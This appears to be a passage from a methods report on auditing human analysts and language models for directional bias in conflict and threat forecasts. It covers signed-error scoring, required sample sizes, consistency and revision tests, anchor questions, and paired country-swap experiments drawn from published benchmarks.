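| Will they attack? | 50 | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| Will the ceasefire hold? | 50 | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| All, as worded | 100 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Will the ceasefire collapse? | 50 | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| All, with higher meaning more threat | 100 | 35% | 25% | +10 |

As worded, the questions show no lean at all. To find it, the auditor turns every reassuring question around, replacing f with 1 − f and o with 1 − o, so that a higher number always means more threat. The ceasefire forecasts then become forecasts of collapse, and the 10-point lean appears. The Brier score stays the same throughout, because turning a question around changes only the sign of its error. (The method assumes that an assessor who gives a 60% chance of a ceasefire holding would give a 40% chance of its collapsing, which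 a consistency check can test.)

The American sentence about Iraq can count as a large overestimate or a large underestimate, depending on whether it is recorded as worded or as the probability of a threat. If the expert who judged it wrong was correct, the forecast as worded gave 79% to something that did not happen, an error of +79 points. Recorded as the probability of a threat, it gave 21% to a danger that was real, an error of −79 points.

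A lean can also look like underconfidence. In the example, events rated at 30% happened 20% of the time and events rated at 60% happened 70% of the time, which is the pattern underconfidence produces. The two are hard to separate whenever analysts rate most dangers as unlikely, because an underconfident forecast of an unlikely danger overstates it. The Canadian result can therefore be read another way. The 7.6 points of underconfidence would have been about 7.6 points of lean towards threat if every event rated below one half had been a danger and every event rated above it a reassurance, and about as much lean the other way if the reverse were true. The real mixture was surely somewhere between. It cannot be determined from the published averages, but someone with the original wording could find it by sorting the forecasts.

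People who know the outcomes should not do the sorting, since they might be tempted to classify a difficult case in the way that suits their conclusion. Some questions, such as whether a particular candidate will win an election, may have no agreed threat direction and should be left out of this calculation.

### How many forecasts an audit needs

Even an unbiased assessor will have a run of errors on one side by chance. The number of forecasts needed to tell bias from chance depends on how widely the errors spread. For the Canadian analysts, the spread was about 0.27, the square root of 0.074.

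The average of N independent errors has a standard error of S/√N, which is how far it typically strays from the true lean by luck. Under the usual 5% standard, an auditor reports a lean when the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true lean has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.80 in all. Writing L for the true lean gives:

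L = 2.80 × S/√N, and so N = (2.80 × S/L)²

With S = 0.27 and L = 0.05, the formula gives about 230 forecasts. By the same formula, ten forecasts can reliably reveal a lean only if it is at least about 24 points (closer to 27 with the small-sample correction). A list of ten famous intelligence failures would therefore be too short to show a moderate lean, even if somebody had chosen them at random.

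Less accurate forecasters have wider errors and need more questions. The last column below uses a spread of 0.41, roughly what GPT-4o produced in a test described later.

| Lean to detect | Forecasts needed, spread of 0.27 | Forecasts needed, spread of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15 | 33 |
| 10 points | 58 | 132 |
| 5 points | 230 | 530 |
| 2 points | 1,430 | 3,300 |

By this formula, the 1,514 Canadian forecasts could reveal a bias of about 2 points if someone first recoded them so that a higher probability always meant a greater threat. But the formula assumes that the errors are independent, and they rarely are when forecasts cover one region in the same few years. The Arab uprisings of 2011 fell within the study period, and such a shock can throw off dozens of forecasts at once.

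Such overlap can greatly increase the number of forecasts an auditor needs. If forecasts come in batches of m about the same crisis, and errors within a batch have a correlation of r, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many forecasts as if all errors were independent. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that multiplier is 3.7, so 230 forecasts become about 850. An auditor therefore learns much less from fifty questions about one war than from one question about each of fifty disputes.

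Splitting the forecasts by type also increases the number needed. An assessor can overstate readiness while understating intent, so an auditor who wants to detect a 5-point lean in capability, readiness and intent separately needs about 230 forecasts of each. The formula is also less reliable for rare events. An assessor who gives a 6% chance to attacks that happen 3% of the time is doubling their probability, but the lean is only 3 points. Detecting it would take about 250 forecasts according to the formula, but only seven or eight of them would end in an attack, which is too few for the formula to be trustworthy.

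### Language models on conflict questions

A language model can answer 230 questions in minutes, so audits of models are limited by the number of outcomes available to score against. Nemkova's comparison had 660 outcomes from 22 countries and territories. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from little-covered countries, while GPT-4o predicted it in none of the 120 cases from heavily covered ones.

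Nemkova also compared the two models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, which used eleven measures of recent violence but not the country's identity. The comparison used the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct warnings divided by the sum of all warnings and all actual escalations, so higher is better. The regression scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333. Answering "yes" every time also scored 0.333.

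A count of the warnings shows the direction of bias, which an F1 score doesn't. The numbers below are approximate because they were worked out backwards from the published error rates.

| Forecaster | Little-covered countries | Moderately covered | Heavily covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual escalations | 53 | 74 | 5 | 132 |
| Llama 3.3 | 210 | 211 | 35 | 456 |
| GPT-4o | 145 | 128 | 0 | 273 |
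| Regression | 117 | 117 | 22 | 256 |
| Llama 3.3 with recent event counts | 70 | 96 | 35 | 201 |
| GPT-4o with recent event counts | 43 | 84 | 27 | 154 |

If each warning counts as a forecast of 100% and each "no" as 0%, Llama was biased towards escalation by 49 points overall, GPT-4o by 21 and the regression by 19. The regression was more accurate than GPT-4o but nearly as biased. It gave too many warnings partly because it was deliberately trained to count each escalation more heavily than each quiet period. Although sensible for an alarm, that weighting is a bad choice for producing a best estimate.

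The last two rows show that the three months of event counts that lowered both models' overall scores also removed most of their lean. GPT-4o's overall lean fell from 21 points to 3, but only about 24 of its 154 warnings came before a real escalation, compared with about 31 expected if the warnings had been assigned at random. A model can have almost no directional bias and still do no better than chance, so auditors should always report a measure of accuracy alongside the mean signed error.

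These figures come from one run of each model, and the models gave yes-or-no answers without probabilities. Nemkova points out that other models, especially those trained to reason at length before answering, might behave differently. The 30% threshold for escalation is somewhat arbitrary.

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* measured net bias, the difference between two error rates, in how models classified past violent events in Cameroon and Nigeria. In Cameroon, Google's Gemma 3 labelled 62 of 339 battles as attacks on civilians but none of 362 attacks on civilians as battles, a difference of 18.3 percentage points. The difference was 10.3 points for Meta's Llama 3.2 and within about half a point of zero for two models that the researchers had trained further on 81,104 African conflict events.

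A model that is neutral overall after further training may still lean for or against particular actors. One of the two retrained models was 8 points more likely to wrongly report violence against civilians when state forces were involved than when they were not. Mistral, which had not been retrained, leaned the other way in Nigeria, where it was 22.5 points more likely to miss attacks on civilians by state forces than by other armed groups. For an analyst judging a government's army, a lean for or against state forces matters more than the overall figure.

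The lean also changed with the number of worked examples in the request. With three examples, OLMo 2 leaned 1.6 points towards reporting attacks on civilians in Cameroon, and with five it leaned 10.4 points. Llama 3.2's lean fell from 1.5 points to almost zero. An audit result therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and changing either calls for a new audit.

The four general models tested on West Africa were small models that anyone can download. By late 2026, they, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o were all well behind the best available models. Their errors show what kinds of directional bias can occur and how to measure them, but they are poor evidence about the models an agency would choose now.

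### A lean towards "yes"

Broader tests have the same wording problem as the Canadian forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and calculated each model's mean signed error. On average, all three overestimated the chance of events happening: GPT-4o by 11.8 percentage points, a Claude Sonnet model by 7.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.0. On geopolitical questions, they overestimated by an average of 7.4 points. With this many questions, luck is not a plausible explanation for the errors.

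But this lean is towards "yes", which may mean a war or a peace treaty. Nobody can tell from Spiro's averages whether the models overstated threats until someone recodes the questions so that "yes" always means the more threatening outcome. The lean may not be stable either. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared models' accuracy on scientific questions and on reversed versions of them. In that test, GPT-4o leaned strongly towards "no", while the newer GPT-5.4 leaned mildly towards "yes". GPT-4o thus leaned in opposite directions on the two sets of questions, which is a good reason to test a model on questions like those it will face in use.

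Spiro also found that the three models' errors were highly correlated, with an average of 0.77, and concluded that consulting all three is barely better than consulting one. This correlation somewhat overstates how alike the models are, because each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Even forecasters who had never shared information would show correlated errors, and two people who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1. For an audit, it is more important that all three mean errors had the same sign, so averaging the models would have left a bias of about 11 points.

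On 90 geopolitical questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the collective forecasts of humans on Metaculus were 6.8 points too high, almost the same as the models' average for geopolitics. Spiro suggests that the models learned to overestimate from human writing. That is possible, but the two groups were not doing quite the same task, because the models answered years later and may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

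Many tests of newer models cannot show whether a model's errors lean in one direction. Cho and Koshiyama included models from 2026, but they used everyday scenarios with no outcomes to check. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* used an unfolding war, but its summary score adds up the sizes of the errors without their signs. Researchers who already have forecasts and outcomes could fix this with little extra work by also publishing the mean signed error, with the questions sorted by threat.

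### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI systems are now about as accurate overall as professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots, which are AI systems set up to forecast. In summer 2026 the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question on the contest's scale, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot in summer 2026. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so an agency that picks an average system should not expect it to perform as well as the best.

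In July 2026, a second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions. But two separate comparisons agree, which makes near-parity fairly convincing.

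Neither contest was an audit for directional bias, and a system could do well in both while overstating threats by a few percentage points. Some systems may also have owed their accuracy to prediction markets. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that several models copied the current market odds when ForecastBench supplied them. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the odds it was given. Scoring such a model measures the market's bias. The model's own bias may appear only on questions without a market, which include most of what a military staff wants to know.

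### Quick questions and slow ones

Scoring works best on questions that resolve soon. ForecastBench included a question on whether riots in the Philippines over 30 days would exceed their recent average, and another on whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military and other uniformed casualties within four months. Most of the Canadian forecasts extended no more than a year ahead. Such forecasts are useful to a government, but they are very different from judging how well an army would fight in three years' time.

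Judgments of readiness are especially likely to go unscored, because most are conditional on an attack that may never happen. Mandel and Barnes set aside all conditional forecasts, which were 15% of the judgments in the reports. Another 25% were explanations of past or current events, not forecasts. An agency could therefore score very well on the remaining forecasts even if the judgments left out were seriously biased.

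American estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1960s show that forecasts can be accurate at short range but biased in one direction at long range. An auditor who scored only the forecasts for the next six months would have missed the bias, because those forecasts hardly depended on the mistaken belief about how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted.

Short-term questions are therefore most informative when they rest on the same assumptions as the long-term ones. If an assessment holds that an adversary's air force is well maintained, the auditor can ask the assessor to forecast how many aircraft will fly in next month's exercise, how many will crash this year, and whether a delayed squadron will enter service by its new date. If the air force repeatedly performs worse than the assessor expects, the belief about maintenance is probably too generous, and the long-range judgment built on it probably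 overstates the threat. The auditor can also compare the bias in forecasts made one month, six months and a year ahead. If the bias grows with the length of the forecast, it may be larger still in longer-range judgments, although the auditor cannot calculate how much larger.

Waiting has another drawback for language models. A developer may replace a model within months, so forecasts about the following year will often resolve after the agency has moved to a newer version. The auditor's results would then be reliable but would apply to a model no longer in use.

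## Tests that need no outcome

An auditor can test a model immediately by checking whether its answers to related questions are logically consistent. If the model gives a 40% chance that an adversary will attack this year and a 30% chance that it will attack within two years, at least one figure is wrong, whatever the adversary does. An auditor can also study how an assessor revises its estimates, or compare them with another assessor's, before the outcome is known.

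### Consistency checks

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a large automated test. The researchers took 242 real questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. They used GPT-4o to combine these into sets of logically related questions. They then used further model calls to remove sets that lacked the intended relation or made little sense, such as one about the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Each forecaster answered every question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to match another.

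They tested ten logical relations. The table gives five of them, with examples from threat assessment.

| Check | What has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | Attack; no attack |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | "Will they attack?"; "Will they launch an attack?" |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | Capturing the capital; crossing the border |
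| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | Mobilising; attacking after mobilising; doing both |
| Expected evidence | The chance of A equals its weighted average over whether B happens | Attack, with and without mobilisation |

The other five cover combinations joined by "and" or "or", and a longer chain of conditions.

To measure how badly a set of answers fails, Paleka and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a betting market. Suppose a forecaster will pay 50 cents for a bet on "attack" and 60 cents for a bet on "no attack", each worth a dollar if it comes true. A trader who sells the forecaster both bets collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee however events turn out, under the pricing rules of a standard automated market. For an event with a stated probability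 a, and its opposite with a stated probability b, it is:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a model gives 50% to an attack and 60% to no attack, V is about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. These answers add up to ten points more than 100%. An error of the same size produces a higher V when one of the answers is near 0% or 100%. For example, V is about 0.057 if the model gives 1% to an attack and 89% to no attack. This sensitivity is useful to an auditor because most attacks are unlikely.

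OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the real question sets and the paraphrase check on 56%. Less consistent models also tended to be less accurate. The correlation between the overall arbitrage measure and the Brier score was 0.62 on the real questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The corresponding correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional check, and 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation check. Part of the link arises because better models do better in general. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the same two sets, so the overall consistency measure was only somewhat more informative about accuracy than an exam.

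Paleka and colleagues also corrected a model's forecasts to make them consistent, and the forecasts became more consistent on the relations used for the correction but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to every question.

Later work has found a similar link between consistency and accuracy, with similar limits. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee from each model's combined answers. The trader could make about a hundred times as much from the least consistent model as from the most consistent one, although the models' Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The rankings by consistency and by Brier score agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. Adding a news headline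 made answers less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold. The reports attached to an analyst's request may also make answers less consistent.

Newer models still give contradictory forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not. The sum of the two probabilities was typically about 22 points away from 100%. Adjusting the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of probabilities removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%.

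Their example of an election shows why the gain was so small. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the right figures are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it wrong. Yuan and colleagues improved the score by 9.3% by training a second model to read the reasoning behind each forecast, but they trained it partly on real outcomes.

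Failure rates also depend on the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple consistency measures. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests models within a single conversation and across separate ones, and treats consistency within one conversation as the weaker requirement. Separate conversations are the better test for an agency, since different officers will ask related questions on different days. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also reduces its contradictions, even when the training doesn't target consistency. If developers do more of this training, more models will pass and the checks will give an auditor less information.

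These checks are attractive mainly because they work on forecasts over any time horizon. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 of them on questions that resolve in 2028, and an auditor could write others about an adversary's army in 2040.

### What a consistent answer can hide

A model that gives a 30% chance of attack and a 70% chance of no attack is consistent, so it passes the negation check. But if the right chance of attack is 10%, the model still overstates the threat by 20 points.

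A little algebra shows which kind of lean the check can reveal. Let p be the correct probability of attack, a the model's answer to "Will they attack?" and b its answer to "Will they refrain from attacking?" The errors are a − p and b − (1 − p), and their average is:

(a + b − 1)/2

The unknown p cancels out, so a model that answers 40% and 80% leans towards "yes" by 10 points on this pair, whatever the truth is. An auditor could therefore take an afternoon to measure, without knowing any outcomes, the lean towards "yes" that Spiro found in three models.

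To measure a lean towards threat, the auditor has to turn the second question around so that a higher number means more danger. The errors become a − p and (1 − b) − p, with an average of:

(a + 1 − b)/2 − p

The correct probability, p, is still unknown. The model's two answers imply threat estimates of 40% and 20%, which average 30%. That average is too high if p is 10% and too low if p is 50%. More questions of this kind won't help, because each has its own unknown probability.

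### Revisions that tend to go one way

A forecaster who expects to lower an estimate next month should lower it now. An unbiased forecaster may make large revisions, but nobody should be able to predict their direction.

If forecasters use all the information they have, each revision should be unrelated to the ones before it. Nordhaus (1987) tested this in *Forecasting Efficiency* on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated, so one increase tended to precede another. That pattern suggests that forecasters change their minds too slowly, which is different from directional bias. A slow forecaster will underestimate a growing threat and overestimate a shrinking one. Either slowness or directional bias could have produced the four successive increases in American estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range launchers.

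An auditor can test for directional bias by wording every question so that a higher number means more threat, then calculating the average revision. If the estimates tend to fall as evidence comes in, they probably started too high.

Suppose an assessor triples the correct odds of an attack, odds being the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This is how someone would behave who began with an exaggerated view of the adversary and then interpreted every piece of evidence correctly. If the correct probability is p, the assessor reports:

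q = 3p/(1 + 2p)

Evidence then arrives that is equally likely to be reassuring or alarming.

| | Before | After reassuring evidence | After alarming evidence | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance, correct figure | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Even chance, reported figure | 75% | 42.9% | 92.3% | 67.6% |
| Rare threat, correct figure | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Rare threat, reported figure | 5.77% | 2.94% | 8.49% | 5.72% |

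In the first case, the reported figure falls noticeably, from 75% to an average of 67.6%. In the second, it barely falls, from 5.77% to 5.72%, even though the assessor is nearly tripling the probability.

The reason is that an assessor who overrates a threat also expects too much alarming evidence. In the first case, the assessor's own figures imply that alarming evidence will arrive 65% of the time, but it arrives 50% of the time. In the second case, they imply 51%. By the sample-size formula used for scored forecasts, an auditor would need about 87 independent revisions to detect the bias reliably in the first case and about 21,000 in the second.

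Occasional scares make a rare threat easier to audit. Suppose the correct probability usually falls from 2% to 1% but rises to 50% about one time in 49. The tripled estimate then falls by 1.4 points on average, and about 440 revisions would be enough to detect the bias. But the result would depend on the nine or so revisions that involved a scare. Rare threats, which governments most want to judge correctly, are therefore the hardest case for a revision test.

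Questions with a deadline can also mislead an auditor. An unbiased assessor who gives a 10% chance of attack within ten weeks will lower the estimate a little after each week without one. In nine cases out of ten, no attack comes and the record shows only reductions. In the remaining case, the estimate jumps to 100%, which balances the reductions across all ten. An auditor whose sample happens to contain no attacks will therefore see a directional bias that does not exist.

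Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a different revision test. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the current probability. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. Someone who goes from 50% to 80% and back, twice, has a movement of 0.36 but is no more certain than at the start. If that happens often, the forecaster is overreacting to news. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%.

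Excess movement is a poor guide to directional bias. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 60% when 50% was right, then updated correctly until they were nearly certain of the answer. With 100 sequences of forecasts, their test for excess movement detected the error 6% of the time, barely more than its false alarm rate. A simple test of the average revision detected it 52% of the time.

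Revisions can also be predictable for reasons other than directional bias. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An intelligence staff that regularly receives minor alarming reports might raise its estimate too far and later lower it, even if it had no fixed view of the adversary.

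An auditor can quickly produce revisions from a language model by giving it an old file one report at a time. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that replays dated evidence in this way while models repeatedly forecast the same event. The models' forecasts improved most at the steps with the most new evidence. However, revisions from the same crisis can't all be counted as independent observations, even if there are a thousand of them.

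*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examined how models' estimates changed as they reasoned without new evidence. It tested six models on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers, using another model to judge how confident each step sounded. In 51 of 54 set-ups with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, high estimates tended to rise further and low ones to fall further. Models that did this more were also less accurate on forecasting questions. The score doesn't measure directional bias, because a model that becomes more extreme in both directions can be right on average. The average revision would be more useful here, and an auditor could calculate it from the same data.

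Random variation in a model's answers also distorts these tests. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied He's test and Augenblick and Rabin's test to AI agents, and warns that noise biases both in the same direction. Noise affects the average revision less, because random errors in either direction largely cancel. An auditor can also ask the same question several times before adding any evidence. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a model's successive answers should not shift systematically. If they do, the auditor should not attribute the shift to evidence.

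### Comparing one assessor with another

An auditor can give two assessors the same questions and subtract one set of answers from the other. If one model gives an average threat of 35% and another 25%, the first rates threats 10 points higher than the second. As with rival agencies, the gap does not show which is closer to the truth, and both may be far too high.

The comparison needs relatively few questions because each question's difficulty affects both assessors and mostly cancels out in the difference between their answers. If those differences have a spread of 10 points, about 30 unrelated questions are enough to detect a relative lean of 5 points reliably, whereas scoring an accurate assessor against outcomes takes about 230. The comparison is therefore a good way to check whether a new version of a model has shifted, though it cannot show whether the shift was an improvement.

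*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares the direction and size of models' revisions with those of a human crowd, using the crowd's forecasts as a stand-in for the ideal belief given the evidence so far. This is reasonable when no outcome is available, but a model that matches a biased crowd, like the one in Spiro's geopolitical sample, will look unbiased.

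Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. Spiro suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because they learn from much of the same public text, their developers train them on human approval in similar ways, and they have similar designs. His study cannot separate these causes. If the shared text comes mostly from one side of a rivalry, all the models could learn the same view of the other side.

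Models also share errors outside forecasting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

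An agency that gets the same warning from five models should count it as fewer than five independent warnings. Disagreement is more informative, because it proves that at least one model is wrong and shows the auditor where to look.

### Anchor questions

Comparing answers is much more useful when one of them is known to be correct. An auditor can therefore mix anchor questions, whose answers the auditor knows or soon will, with questions that nobody can answer yet. Risk analysts have long used a similar method, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Experts first answer "seed" questions with known answers, and the analysts then give more weight to the experts who did well when combining answers to the unknown questions.

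To test whether a model overstates how ready an adversary's military will be in 2030, an auditor can mix those questions with others about the same military that will resolve within weeks, such as whether an exercise will start on time or a repaired ship will leave port. If the model's estimates are 8 points too high on the short-term questions, its 2030 estimates are probably too high as well.

The evidence does not justify subtracting 8 points from every long-range estimate, because that correction assumes the bias is the same on both kinds of question, which nobody can check until 2030. A model may predict sailing dates accurately and still be badly wrong about whether the crews would fight.

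The model should not be able to identify the anchors as a test, and their answers should not be in its training text or the attached file. The auditor also needs enough anchors on unrelated matters.

Governments know how ready their own forces are, so an auditor could test a model on a friendly brigade. The auditor would assemble the kind of file that satellites and intercepted messages would provide about the brigade, remove its identity, and ask the model how soon it could fight. The auditor could check the answer immediately against the brigade's internal records, if those records were honest. Afghan unit ratings often were not. The model might also judge a named enemy differently from an anonymous brigade, so the auditor would need to repeat the test with different country names.

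### Splitting a readiness judgment into parts

Some judgments about readiness have parts that an auditor can observe long before a war. Suppose a brigade can fight within ten days only if its vehicles run, its crews report for duty, its ammunition arrives, the railway can carry the brigade, and the soldiers are willing to fight. An assessor gives each condition a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying the five gives a 59% chance that the brigade will be ready.

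Exercises by many similar brigades then show that each of the first four conditions holds only 80% of the time. Together they hold 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if every soldier is willing to fight, the chance of readiness is at most 41%, so the estimate of 59% was too high. The auditor can establish this without a war or any information about morale.

Small errors in the parts of an estimate compound into a large overall error. If the correct figure for willingness is also 80%, the correct chance of readiness is 33%, and an assessor who was 10 points too high on each part has overstated the whole by 26 points. An auditor who looked at the parts separately might have dismissed each error as minor.

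The method works less well when the unobserved part matters most, as willingness to fight did in Afghanistan in 2021. If the observed parts had all been excellent, the upper limit would have been close to 100% and would have ruled out almost nothing. Peacetime exercises can also make an army look stronger than it is if it rehearses them, or weaker if it saves its best equipment for war.

Splitting a judgment also lets the auditor check it for consistency. If an assessor's figures for the parts imply 33% but the assessor reports 60% for the whole, the auditor can ask why. There may be a good reason, such as a reserve of vehicles that the list left out. If not, the assessor probably settled on the 60% first. The auditor should collect the figures for the parts and the whole in separate conversations, because a model that sees them together can easily adjust them to agree.

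### Why outcomes are necessary

An auditor who has only an assessor's answers cannot tell whether those answers exaggerate the threat. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of attack in a certain kind of crisis at 30%. That is an exaggeration if adversaries attack in 10% of such crises, but correct if they attack in 30%. The answers are the same in both cases, so any rule that finds bias in the first case will wrongly find it in the second.

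Even a large set of answers can be consistent and still be biased. Andrews and Sarkar rely on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which proves that if no trader can guarantee a profit by betting against a set of probabilities, some possible distribution of events fits them all. Every consistent set of threat assessments, however alarming, is therefore exactly right in some possible world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Without some link to outcomes, an auditor cannot distinguish a consistent bias from a correct belief that the world is more dangerous than others think.

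This argument applies to revision tests too. The auditor caught the assessor who tripled the odds by comparing how much alarming evidence he expected with how much arrived, and evidence from the world is an early, partial outcome. The test is only as reliable as that evidence. Suppose the people who select reports share the assessor's view of the adversary and pass on enough alarming ones to make up 65% of the total. The biased assessor's estimate then stays at 75% on average, so he appears unbiased. An unbiased assessor who doesn't know about the selection starts at 50% and drifts up to 59% on average, so he appears to have been complacent.

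A test that relies on the rarity of past wars still uses a record of outcomes. Because wars are rare, a model that gives a 30% chance of attack in every crisis may well be exaggerating. But this reasoning helps only if the present adversary resembles the past ones, and someone who sees a new danger will deny that it does.

An auditor might instead examine the assessor's reasons. This can expose bad reasoning, but a poorly argued conclusion can still be true. To recognise a false premise, the auditor also has to know facts that the assessor got wrong. The experts who doubted the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes knew such facts. Where nobody does, an auditor can show that an assessor contradicts itself or disagrees with others, but not that it overstates the threat.

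## Experiments that change one feature of a scenario

An auditor who doesn't know how likely an attack is may still know that certain details should not affect the estimate. The same satellite photographs should lead to the same judgment whether the request is in English or Turkish, and whether the officer who sent it is worried or relaxed. In a paired test, the auditor writes two versions of a scenario that differ in one such detail and checks whether the model's judgment changes.

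### How a paired test works

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model rates Country X as more dangerous than Country Y for no good reason. The auditor writes eight scenarios about troops gathering near a border, each with the facts an analyst would want, such as the number of troops and the state of their supplies. Each scenario has two versions that differ only in the country's name. The auditor gives the model each version 20 times in separate conversations, because the answers vary from run to run, and averages the estimated chances of attack.

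| Scenario | Country X | Country Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 35% | +7 |
| 2 | 18% | 16% | +2 |
| 3 | 61% | 50% | +11 |
| 4 | 30% | 31% | −1 |
| 5 | 25% | 17% | +8 |
| 6 | 55% | 49% | +6 |
| 7 | 12% | 9% | +3 |
| 8 | 38% | 34% | +4 |
| Average | 35.1% | 30.1% | +5 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.8/√8, or about 1.3 points. With eight scenarios, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 1.8 to 8.2 points. The model therefore probably gives higher estimates for Country X, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

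Pairing makes this precision possible because two versions of the same scenario differ far less than two separate scenarios do. If the auditor had used eight scenarios for Country X and eight different ones for Country Y, with the same averages and spread, the interval would have run from about −12 to +22 points.

The model's 320 answers count as only eight observations, because repeating a scenario only averages out random variation in the answers. By the sample-size formula used for scored forecasts, an auditor would need about 28 scenarios with this spread to detect a 2-point gap reliably.

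Changes that don't affect a scenario's meaning can also change a model's answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier findings that formatting changes alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The auditor should therefore also compare two wordings of the same scenario about the same country. If rewording alone moves the estimate by 5 points, a 5-point gap between countries is weak evidence of bias.

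Even a clear gap shows only that the model treats the two countries differently. It may still overstate or understate the threat from both.

### Changing the country that receives advice

The largest country-swap experiments on foreign policy come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 66,473 questions, made by inserting different countries' names into 400 scenarios about crises, interventions, cooperation and alliances.

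When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The gap might have arisen because the United States appeared in more violent scenarios, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only scenarios that all five countries shared. The results were largely the same.

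The list of options also affected the results. When the researchers added threatening force as a third choice, Gemini mostly picked it. A model can therefore look warlike partly because the test offered no moderate option.

CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary for policymakers, attributes the differences between countries to the models' training data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the technical paper only raises it as a possibility.

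In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had smaller effects, at most about 8 percentage points for any model.

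The answers also varied between runs. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of those questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single answer is therefore an unreliable measure of how a model usually responds.

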